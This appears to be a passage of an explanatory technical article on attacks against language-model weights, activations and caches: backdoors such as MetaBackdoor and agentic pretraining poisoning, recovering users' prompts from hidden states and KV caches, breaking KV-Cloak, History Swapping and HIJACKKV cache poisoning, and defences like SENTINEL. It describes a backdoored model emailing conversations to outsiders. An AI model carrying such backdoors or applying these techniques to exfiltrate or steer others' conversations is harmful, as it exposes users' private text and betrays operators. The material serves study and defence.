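The false-positive rate matters a great deal because most models presumably have no backdoor. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models on a website have one, and a scanner finds 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of clean models. It would flag nine or ten backdoored models and about 100 clean ones. Someone would have to investigate all the flagged models, though fewer than one in ten would have a backdoor.

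Scanners that look for phrases may also miss triggers that aren't phrases. In MetaBackdoor, an attack from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, the trigger is the length of the input, so a long conversation can set it off without anyone typing anything unusual. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that as few as 90 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor. In one test, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials once the conversation passed 700 tokens. Three existing defences either missed the backdoor or caught it by accident. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

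If the original weights are available, comparing them with the suspect model's is more reliable. Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Normal fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so the altered neurons should stand out. This difference wouldn't help much against *Kerkoporta*, whose LoRA changes are spread across whole weight matrices, as they are in legitimate fine-tuning. The comparison also has to include every component, as *BadEngram* shows, and it can't reveal a backdoor already in the original.

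Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious weight changes when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the cybersecurity company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this approach. He added that catching experimental changes doesn't prove the agents could catch an attacker who designs changes to evade them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind Lazarus, said that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

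Reported results are better for tracing a backdoor after it has acted. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts with insecure code that a model has written. It summarises what makes the code unsafe, searches the fine-tuning data for similar examples, and uses a language model to judge the 500 closest matches. In a collection of more than a million files, it missed fewer than 3 per cent of the poisoned examples and took about 47 seconds per case. Removing the files it identified reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

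CodeTracer requires the training data, so it is useful to a company that trained the model itself and kept the data, but not to someone who downloaded only the weights. It tested three kinds of unsafe code that often appear in innocent programs, so its false-alarm rate depends heavily on how many innocent programs with such code were in the test collection.

### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a weights file so that users can check whether it has changed. The publisher calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The user calculates the hash again and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the file is the one the key's holder signed.

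Checking the file's signature would expose a Lazarus edit made in storage after signing. It wouldn't expose the backdoor in *Kerkoporta*, because the attacker is the publisher and can sign the backdoored file. The signature would be valid and would correctly identify the file's source.

Honest publishers can also sign bad files if someone takes over their systems. In an example from ordinary software, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework on November 17, 2026, under its official name on the main Python package site, where it had over 190,000 downloads a month. The attacker uploaded the second after the site had quarantined the first, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The framework still worked normally while the added code stole passwords and keys. Three security companies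 caught the malicious versions by examining the code, which is much harder to do with weights.

A publisher may also be unaware of the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. The largest model, with four billion weights, still ran the attacker's command about 92 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. An attacker might put such poisoned text on public websites, and a developer who collected it could sign the resulting model in good faith. Poisoned updates in federated learning can have the same result.

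According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, Microsoft is developing signatures, origin checks and automatic weight analysis for models on its Foundry platform. A record of a model's origin could also list the training data and code, so that someone else could repeat the training and compare the results. Repeating the training would be extremely expensive for a large model, and it could miss the second backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues unless the record included proof that the trainer had drawn the random numbers fairly.

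Users who can't verify a model can still limit what it does. Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These limits work even if nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor, but they make the agent slower and less useful to people who want it to work unattended.

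## What do activations reveal to someone who can read them?

Someone who reads a model's activations may learn what another person typed, without affecting how the model works. Research since 2025 has shown that hidden states can usually be turned back into text, although they look like long lists of meaningless decimals. Some systems share hidden states on the assumption that nobody can do this.

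### Where activations leave the user's control

In split inference, a phone or laptop runs the model's first few layers and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. The user's text never leaves the device, and the provider keeps most of the weights to itself. But the server receives activations for every prompt, so its operator can try to reconstruct the text from them.

A busy service's KV caches take up many gigabytes, so providers move them between machines and keep them in shared storage. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services almost always move and store them without encryption, even when they encrypt the user's connection. Confidential computing doesn't necessarily help, because some designs keep the cache outside the protected area for speed, where the operator can read it without breaking into anything.

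Users can also learn about each other from a cache they can't read. When two prompts contain the same passage, many services compute its cache once and reuse it, which makes the second response faster. According to *CachePrune* (2026), an attacker can send guesses, see which ones trigger reuse and piece together someone else's prompt. Luo and colleagues doubt that this is practical when the software stores tokens in blocks of 16, because a guess must match all 16 to trigger reuse. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^80 possible blocks. An attacker who already knows most of a block, for example because the prompt is a standard form with one blank, has far fewer to try. Giving each user a separate cache prevents the attack but loses much of the time and memory that sharing saves.

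### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. This holds even though ReLU turns every negative number into zero and attention blends many tokens together, which could plausibly lose information about the input.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the weights. If the model's nonlinearities are smooth, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, such as a few points on a line or a curve on a sheet of paper.

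Suppose a model has a single weight w, and one prompt gives the hidden state w while another gives w². The two states are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a randomly chosen real number has zero probability of being either. The argument fails for ReLU, which isn't smooth. If the states were ReLU(w) and ReLU(2w), both would be zero whenever w is negative.

One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that the distance isn't zero everywhere. The researchers find one by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random initial weights therefore separate any two prompts with probability one. They also separate all prompts up to the model's maximum length at once, because there are only finitely many. Training preserves this property because a step of gradient descent can't collapse a region of weights with volume into a set with none.

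"Almost surely" allows exceptions that have zero probability. Someone could deliberately create one by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers store rounded ones. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits each it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Beyond a length of about 3,900 tokens, possible prompts outnumber these values, so some long prompts must share a final hidden state, although nearly all such prompts would be gibberish.

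Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two that produced the same state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Even if only one prompt fits a set of hidden states, an attacker still has to find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid searching through them with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point:

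1. Run the model on one possible first token after another until the state at position 1 matches the observed one.
2. Keep that token and try possible second tokens after it until the state at position 2 matches.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

Recovering a 20-token prompt this way takes at most 20 × 50,000 trials, or one million. SIPIT usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On Llama-3.1-8B, it tried roughly 270 tokens for each position, about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

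The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. In principle, the last state alone identifies the prompt, but the researchers leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. The provider already has the weights, and so does anyone attacking a service built on an unmodified open-weight model.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a different search on GPT-2 Small. The search also recovers one token at a time, but it treats the token's embedding as a list of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent changes these numbers until the model's last-layer state is close to the observed one. The program then looks up the nearest real tokens and tests them. It recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly. That rose to 97.5 per cent when it could take more steps and test up to 10,000 tokens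 per position, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so part of the gain came from trial and error. On 100 of the same prompts, SIPIT recovered every one and was 27 to 47 times faster.

The slower method failed most often on "the", "and", "of" and commas, whose embeddings are close together, and rarely on names, technical terms or digits. A reader can usually guess a missing "the", so the share of prompts recovered exactly understates how much private information leaks. The attacker can also tell when a recovery has gone wrong, because one wrong token causes a mismatch at every later position. By the end of the prompt, the total mismatch was about ten billion times larger than in a correct recovery.

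Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing hidden states is storing its users' text and should have the same legal duties as a company that stores the text itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, but that opinion concerned training data and didn't consider the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

### Reading prompts in split inference

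*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ActInv, an attack that an honest-but-curious server can run if it knows the weights of the client's layers. ActInv starts with random embeddings for the whole prompt. It adjusts them all at once by gradient descent until the client's layers would turn them into the activations the server received, then replaces each one with the nearest real token. Attackers can recover training data from gradients in much the same way.

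The tests of ActInv covered ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights. The client ran the first five blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. On general questions and on patients' messages to doctors, 96 to 100 per cent of the tokens ActInv returned were correct, depending on the model, and it found 92 to nearly 100 per cent of the tokens in the prompts.

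ActInv took about seven minutes per prompt on one graphics card for a model with eight billion weights. On prompts cut to a tenth of their length, which averaged only about four tokens, it was as accurate as SIPIT and took 47 seconds, while SIPIT took nearly five minutes. The time difference should grow with prompt length because SIPIT handles each position separately.

Running more blocks on the client offers some protection against ActInv. With Qwen3-0.6B and half the activation values set to zero, the share of tokens the attack recovered correctly fell from 99.8 per cent after two blocks to 77.7 per cent after seven. Fan and colleagues suggest that each block discards information and makes the attack's optimisation harder. Given the injectivity theorem, the harder optimisation is probably the main reason. Nikolaou and colleagues found that hidden states in GPT-2 Small usually move further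 apart with depth, and that SIPIT took only slightly longer on the last layers than on the first.

Splitting a larger model at a deeper layer doesn't reliably protect the prompt either. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack that recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the activations of a middle layer of Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. A deeper split also means the phone has to run more of the model, which defeats much of the purpose of using a server.

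### Three ways to read a KV cache

For each token, the cache stores a key and a value at every layer. The model computes the value v by multiplying the layer's input x by a matrix, v = Wx. It computes the key in a similar way, then usually rotates it by an amount that depends on the token's position. Luo and colleagues tested three attacks on these keys and values.

The inversion attack recovers x from v = Wx by undoing the multiplication. If W = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and v = (5, 3), the only possible x is (2, 1). In the first layer, x reveals the token's embedding and therefore the token. But most newer models use matrices with fewer rows than columns to keep the cache small. If W = [2, 1] and v = 5, then x could be (2, 1), (1, 3) or infinitely many other pairs. The attack also fails in deeper layers, where x is no longer the embedding of a single token.

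However, a narrow matrix doesn't protect the first layer. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that in many models, the first-layer value depends only on the token. So an attacker can build a table of the values for every token in the vocabulary and look up each stolen value in it.

The collision attack works at any layer. Like SIPIT, it tries possible tokens one position at a time, but it compares cache entries instead of hidden states. It starts with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability and accepts one whose cache entry is unusually close to the stolen one. It sometimes accepts a wrong token, which then becomes part of the preceding text used in every later comparison. An attacker who can run known text through the service and read the resulting cache can calibrate how close a match should be, which makes these mistakes much rarer.

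In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The model continues as if it had just processed the conversation. The attacker needs the cache from all layers and gets rougher results, but has to run the model only once.

The table shows how similar in meaning the recovered text was to the original. A perfect score is 1, and unrelated text scores around 0.1 or less.

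| Model attacked | Weights the attacker had | Inversion, first layer | Calibrated collision, first / middle / last layer | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Same | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Same | 0.07 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Same | 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.61 |
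| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning an open model in private gave partial protection, but the attacks failed completely when the attacker had only the weights of a separately trained model. Keeping its weights secret therefore makes a provider much safer from an outsider who steals only the cache, but not from its own staff.

### Noise and rounding

Injectivity guarantees that two tokens give different states, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum difference. If the states differ by a billionth, a tiny error can make it impossible to tell which token is right. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

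Rounding all 4,096 entries of a hidden state to the nearest 0.01 typically moves the state by about 0.18. SIPIT would still work if the closest candidates were 0.62 apart, the smallest distance measured in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but not if they were 0.001 apart, the smallest in the first layer. These are distances between whole prompts, so they are only a rough guide to the distances between candidates for one position.

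The half-distance rule covers the worst possible error. An attacker who picks the closest candidate makes a mistake only when the error pushes the state toward a wrong candidate, and random noise is spread over thousands of directions. Recovery can therefore succeed despite much more random noise than the theorem guarantees.

There is less evidence about rounding. SIPIT recovered every token from two models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, but the leaked states were not rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues leave approximate recovery under noise or rounding to future work, so it isn't clear how coarsely a client would have to round its activations to prevent recovery, or how much accuracy the model would lose.

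Fan and colleagues measured how noise affects ActInv. On Qwen3-0.6B, noise of size 0.1 only reduced the share of tokens recovered correctly to 94.5 per cent. Noise of size 1 reduced it to 3.6 per cent but also ruined the model's answers. In one example, the model was asked why people enjoy horror films and replied about the profitability of an investment. At the same noise level, 79 per cent of the tokens recovered from Falcon3-1B were still correct.

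Setting the smallest 70 per cent of activation values to zero reduced the share of recovered tokens that were correct to 69.6 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B. Fan and colleagues propose PriPert, which instead chooses which values to remove to cause the largest errors in the reconstruction. Removing the same proportion this way reduced the share to 18 per cent, and they report a small loss in the quality of the model's answers.

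PriPert may be weaker against an attack designed for it. ActInv compares the direction of its own full activation vector with that of the vector the client sent, including the zeros. The removed entries still count toward the length of ActInv's own vector and so affect the result, although Fan and colleagues argue that the zeros don't affect the comparison. An attacker could instead compare only the remaining entries, which are exact. A client using Qwen3-0.6B would still send about 300 of them per token, probably enough for a search like SIPIT's to identify the right token.

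Adding noise to KV caches has similar problems. Luo and colleagues tested it with differential privacy, where a higher epsilon means a weaker privacy guarantee. Privacy researchers usually aim for an epsilon in single digits, but they used 100 million because stricter settings brought the models' accuracy close to zero. Even at that setting, LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.8 to 28.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, the calibrated collision attack still scored at least 0.97 at every layer tested.

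### Shuffling or encrypting the cache

Standard encryption hides the cache without affecting accuracy, but Luo and colleagues measured that it takes about 3.0 seconds per gigabyte, almost as long as the 3.4 seconds the model needed to compute the cache. Their proposed scheme, KV-Cloak, takes 0.015 seconds per gigabyte. It divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, puts the rows of each block in a new random order and mixes the numbers using secret matrices. Sixteen rows have about 21 trillion possible orders, too many for an attacker to try in combination with the other secrets.

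Yi and colleagues broke KV-Cloak in November 2026 by sending it a prompt that repeats one token. This makes all 16 rows of a block identical, so reordering them has no effect. Versions of the block then differ only in the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row so that the legitimate user can undo the scheme. The marker can be in 16 places, so the attacker sees 16 versions of the block instead of 21 trillion. Subtracting one version from another cancels the repeated token and leaves only the marker, transformed by a secret matrix. The attacker can calculate the secrets from these differences and the known value of the repeated token.

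A prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials. KV-Cloak uses the same matrices for later requests, so the attacker could then decode other people's blocks. The researchers recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, using the first-layer caches of eleven models. They couldn't directly recover the order of the tokens within each block, and when they used a language model to guess it, only 28.6 per cent of the tokens ended up in the right place.

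Unordered tokens can still reveal private details. In another test, the attacker knew the rest of the message and had a list of 100 candidates for the missing detail, such as a password or card number. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker identified the right one 97.5 per cent of the time.

The attack works only if the attacker can read both caches and the attacker's prompt runs under the same secrets as the victim's. When the researchers changed the secrets, recovery fell to 0.4 per cent until they repeated the calibration. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a scheme that uses a new secret matrix A for every batch. A trusted processor multiplies the hidden states H by A and sends the result to an untrusted processor, which multiplies it by the weights W. Since (AH)W = A(HW), the trusted processor can remove A afterwards.

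Yi and colleagues return to standard encryption to protect stored caches. Their system, VeilKV, also rejects altered caches and encrypts text shared by many users, such as standard instructions, only once. On Llama-3.1-8B, protecting the cache of a prompt of up to 767 tokens took 103 to 555 milliseconds, depending on length, compared with 32 to 33 milliseconds for KV-Cloak. For the longest prompts, VeilKV's time is again roughly 3 seconds per gigabyte. The server must still decrypt the cache before the model can use it, so someone who can read the server's working memory can read the cache there, unless the hardware encrypts that memory too.

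## What can someone do who can alter activations?

Someone who can write to a model's activations can change its answers without modifying the weights file. In one case, this is equivalent to editing the weights, so it helps to separate that case first.

### When an activation edit is also a weight edit

A layer computes h = Wx + b. If an attacker adds the same list of numbers v to the result every time, then

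h + v = (Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

If an attacker adds the same vector v to a layer's values before ReLU on every input, the model behaves exactly as if v had been added to the layer's bias. In the toy layer, the input (1, 0, 2) gives h = (1, 1). Adding v = (0, −3) gives (1, −2), and ReLU turns the −2 into zero. Changing the bias from (0, −1) to (0, −4) has the same effect for every input. An attacker can therefore test a constant edit on a running model and later save it in the weights file, where a comparison with the original weights would expose it.

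An edit that the attacker chooses afresh for each prompt has no equivalent change to the weights. Suppose two customers type the same words and the attacker adds v for only one of them. Fixed weights would give both customers the same activations, so no change to the weight file could produce this result. Checking the file wouldn't reveal the edit, and running a fixed test input through the model, as *LM-Fix* does, would reveal it only if the attacker also altered the activations during the test.

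### How much text can one vector dictate?

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control an attacker gains by editing activations. He took a prompt of random tokens and added adjustable numbers to the embeddings of the first *a* tokens. He then tuned those numbers by gradient descent, normally for 300 steps, to make the model continue with a chosen sequence of *t* random tokens. The attack succeeded only if the model ranked the correct token first at every position in that sequence.

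Longer sequences were harder to force. For each *a*, Fort found the length at which half the attempts succeeded, and this length grew in proportion to *a*:

t_max = κa

He calls κ the attack multiplier. It is the number of later tokens an attacker can dictate for each token whose activations they control. The table gives κ and the model width for eight small models.

| Model | Width | Attack multiplier κ | Input bits needed per output bit |
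|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |

In the two largest Pythia models, altering one token's activations let an attacker dictate more than 100 tokens exactly. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 unrelated tokens between the altered token and the target tokens made no visible difference, and with 2,000 tokens in between, the attacker could still dictate about eight.

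Fort explains the proportional growth by counting bits. These models choose each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so specifying one token takes about 15.6 bits. One token's activations in Pythia-70M consist of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. If each bit the attacker controlled could determine one bit of the output, they could dictate 8,192 / 15.6, or about 525 tokens. The measured figure was 24 tokens, so the attacker needed to control about 22 bits of activations for each bit of output.

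Further experiments support this account. When Fort allowed himself to change only a half, a quarter or an eighth of the activation entries, the amount of text he could dictate shrank in proportion. When one edit had to produce a different continuation for each of several prompts, the amount per prompt shrank in proportion to the number of prompts, so an attacker targeting eight prompts can dictate only about an eighth as much text in each.

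The multiplier evidently depends on training as well as width, since Phi-1's is a third of Pythia-1.4B's although the two models have the same width. If the last column of the table were the same for all models, the multiplier would depend only on width. In the summary, Fort gives a range of about 16 to 25 for that column and calls it remarkably constant. This is fairly accurate for the Pythia family, but Phi-1 needs 49 bits. Fort put no limit on the size of the edits, so some may have produced activations that a simple monitor could recognise as abnormal.

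### Why choosing tokens gives less control

An ordinary user can choose tokens but not activations. To compare the two, Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token prompt. His program tried the whole vocabulary at the first position, kept the best token, and moved on to the next. Forcing four output tokens took about 33 replacements, a multiplier of 0.12. The multiplier for activations was about 200 times higher.

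Choosing a token selects one of about 50,000 points in a 512-dimensional space, while someone who can write activations can choose any point in it. Counting the bits an attacker controls therefore predicts that activation attacks will be about 525 times as effective as token attacks. Tokens did better than predicted and were more than twice as effective as activations for each bit the attacker controlled, probably because models are trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors. The search may also have missed better token combinations, since it never went back to change an earlier choice.

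Later work on compressing text confirms that one vector can control a great deal of output. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training an extra input vector until an unmodified model reproduces a given text from it. One vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens. The capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's formula would suggest, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B. Capacity was also higher for text that was more predictable to the model. Fort used random tokens, which are the least predictable, so his multipliers may understate how much ordinary prose an attacker could make a model produce, although his first trials with natural text showed no big difference.

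It is less clear what these vectors contain. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that training from different random starting points often produces very different vectors for the same text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that a vector can work by drawing the model's attention to itself and steering the output in a brittle way, without holding information that the model can use for anything else, so the vector is not necessarily a compact summary of the text. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants the model to print particular words, but an edit that works this way may fail when the rest of the prompt changes.

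### Overwriting a conversation's cache

Few attackers can edit embeddings as Fort did. A KV cache is a more realistic target because it often leaves the machine that computed it. The model uses the cached keys and values to produce each token, so an attacker who changes them can change what the model treats as the earlier conversation.

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tested an attack they call History Swapping. They asked a model to explain how to extract espresso. Separately, they had the same model write about the life cycle of a star and saved the cache. Partway through the espresso answer, they replaced the most recent part of its cache with a block of the same size from the star cache, without changing the visible prompt.

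The experiments covered 324 configurations on four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The configurations varied in the length of the answer, the moment of the swap, the share of the cache replaced and the layers affected. The topic changed in 64 configurations, about a fifth, all of which replaced the cache in every layer. It never changed when the cache was replaced in only the first or last quarter of the layers. The settings imply that 108 configurations replaced the cache in every layer, so about 59 per cent of those changed the topic.

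The attacker had little control over the result. In one set of runs on the eight-billion-weight model, replacing 25 per cent of the cache left the topic unchanged for about 800 tokens, after which the model began writing about stars. Replacing 50 per cent made it repeat "1000" until it ran out of space. Replacing 75 per cent changed the topic at once, but the model still ended with a neat table of espresso variables. The rest of the cache still held the original request, which may explain why the model produced the table.

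History Swapping needs only a cache from the same model, not gradient descent. But it changes the general topic, while Fort dictated exact words. Ganesh and colleagues tested only one pair of topics, so their success rate may not apply to others. They call for better protection of cache access but don't propose a specific design. Encryption that also rejects altered data, as in VeilKV from the previous section, would stop someone who can reach only the stored or transmitted cache.

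### Poisoning a shared cache with ordinary queries

An attacker may be able to corrupt a cache without write access. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits a shortcut that some services use to save computation.

Most services that reuse caches do so only when two prompts begin with the same text. This is safe from the attack because the stored keys and values for that shared text are the ones the model would have computed anyway.

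The riskier method is position-independent reuse. The service stores the cache for a passage and reuses it wherever the same passage appears, even after different text. This saves more work, but the stored numbers still reflect whatever came before the passage the first time. The attack uses this in four steps:

1. The attacker picks a harmless passage that other people are likely to use, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions.
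2. They send it to the service with a specially chosen string of tokens in front.
3. The service computes the cache for the passage, which now carries the influence of that string, and stores it under the passage's text.
4. Another user sends the same passage with a question. The service finds a match and loads the attacker's version.

The victim's prompt contains no malicious text, so a filter that checks the prompt will not detect the attack. The attacker finds the string on their own computer, using a gradient-guided search that simulates the victim's query. A string of 32 tokens was enough, whereas placing false information before the passage worked only 23.5 per cent of the time, and an instruction to give the wrong answer worked 17.5 per cent of the time.

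Zhang and colleagues tested three models with about eight billion weights on general and medical questions. They designed each string to produce one particular wrong answer to one question. Their headline success rate of 94 per cent matches the share of answers that changed in any way. The attacker's chosen answer appeared about 90 per cent of the time, averaged over the same results.

Services that use position-independent reuse often recompute a small part of the loaded cache, because reuse makes answers less accurate even without an attack. The next table shows how often the attacker got the answer they wanted under three ways of choosing what to recompute. Unless stated otherwise, the poisoned cache supplied 30 per cent of the victim's context, and the service recomputed a tenth of it.

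| Condition | Chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Standard test on Llama-3.1-8B | 85–94% |
| Poisoned cache supplies only 10% of the context | 53–71% |
| 1,024 unrelated tokens come before the question | 48–58% |
| Service recomputes half of the poisoned cache | 31–49% |
| Attacker prepared the string on a different model | 9–46% |

The last row matters most for closed models, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Even there, the attack changed the answer in some way in at least 62 per cent of cases, so it changes answers more reliably than it produces the one the attacker wants. The attacker also has to guess what the victim will ask, but not the exact wording, since the attack worked 94 per cent of the time on paraphrased questions.

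The attacker must also act before the service stores a clean cache for the passage, as it often will have for popular ones, because it then has no reason to store the attacker's. An obscure passage is easier to poison, but fewer people will use it. The main experiments assumed that no clean cache was already stored. Zhang and colleagues consider moderately popular material the best target, such as shared documents, code files and instructions for agents. They ran everything on their own machines and attacked no live service, but they warned the founders of a startup that sells this kind of cache reuse.

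### Making cache reuse safer

Recomputing more of the cache weakens the attack. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the attack still succeeded 73 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of the cache was recomputed. Recomputing 80 per cent reduced the success rate to 11.5 per cent, but with about 3.5 times the overhead, which gives up most of the benefit of reuse. Removing or compressing parts of the cache did little, because these methods keep the most influential entries, including the attacker's.

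Zhang and colleagues suggest that a service could recompute the most influential entries and compress the irrelevant ones, so that most of what the model uses comes from the current user's own prompt. The service could also recompute a sample of entries and refuse to reuse the cache if the new numbers differ too much from the stored ones.

The second rule may be hard to apply. In the paper's own measurements, ordinary reuse changes keys by about 50 per cent and values by about 25 per cent, while a change of 20 per cent is enough to alter the model's output. A limit low enough to be safe could therefore reject nearly all honest reuse. A service can avoid the problem by computing each passage's cache with no text before the passage, so that an attacker's string has no effect on the cache. Giving each user a separate cache would also work.

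### Corrupting activations during training

Activations also pass between machines during training. A large model may not fit on one volunteer's graphics card, so some projects divide its layers among many participants, an approach called pipeline parallelism. Each participant runs a few layers and sends the resulting activations to the next. After the last layer, the participants pass back the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. Federated clients, by contrast, normally train the whole model.

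A false message changes the weights of participants who follow the protocol. In the gradient G = δxᵀ, x now comes from the previous participant. The toy layer's gradient had zeros in its middle column because the middle input was zero. Suppose the previous participant sends (1, 5, 2) instead of (1, 0, 2). Even if δ stayed at (0.5, −1), G would become

[[0.5, 2.5, 1], [−1, −5, −2]]

and the honest participant would change two weights that it should have left alone. A false gradient does similar damage in the other direction, because the participant who receives it uses it to compute δ. False activations usually do more harm. They disturb every later layer on the way forward and the gradients of all layers on the way back, while a false gradient affects only earlier layers.

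Several machines normally hold copies of the same layers and average their weight gradients, so an error in one copy's gradients spreads to all the copies. Methods for rejecting poisoned updates examine that averaging step but not the messages between layers, which can be false even when the machine that receives them computes its update correctly.

### SENTINEL's checkpoints between layers

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose routing all messages between layers through trusted computers called verifier nodes. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations it has seen:

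new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current average across machines

It does the same for gradients, with 0.8 and 0.2. The verifier then compares each new message with the running average on four measures, such as the typical size of the difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It sets the limits from the normal spread of recent honest messages. The verifier bans a machine that exceeds a limit five times, but 100 clean steps in a row erase one violation. It bans a machine immediately for an extreme message.

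One bad message can make honest machines further along look suspicious, so the verifier that detects it signals later verifiers to ignore the affected batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers substitute their average gradient so that training continues.

This requires the verifiers and the machines that run the first and last layers to be honest, along with most machines in every group of layers. Training also begins with 1,000 steps in which only honest machines take part, so that the verifiers can learn what normal messages look like.

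The main tests trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 machines. A quarter of the machines in each group were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious machines attacked at the same time. This table shows some of the results after 5,000 steps. A lower loss is better.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
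| Activations of zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients replaced by subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Sending zeros raised the loss to 11.76, about what the model would get by guessing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. SENTINEL prevented this and usually banned the attackers after six or seven steps, but it missed every attacker who reversed the signs of gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, and the losses mostly support this. Still, a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means that the model gives the correct next token about 16 per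 cent less probability on average.

The loss also measures only general damage. A backdoor can leave the loss almost unchanged, and Dolatabadi and colleagues say their method does not cover backdoors.

SENTINEL's results were more uneven in harder tests. When three in eight machines were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, it detected 87 to 92 per cent of them, depending on the training data. On a model with four billion weights and 176 machines, it detected 69 per cent, though the final loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack. In one test on a model with 1.2 billion weights, more than 60 per cent of the machines it banned were honest. It did detect every attacker who knew the method and tried to imitate the running average.

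An older approach gives every task to two machines and compares the results. This catches all the attacks but halves the training speed. Verifiers can run on ordinary processors, at an estimated 15 cents an hour each, compared with $1.21 for a training machine. The project's organiser would have to run the verifiers, which would make the training less decentralised.

### Intruders, customers and volunteers

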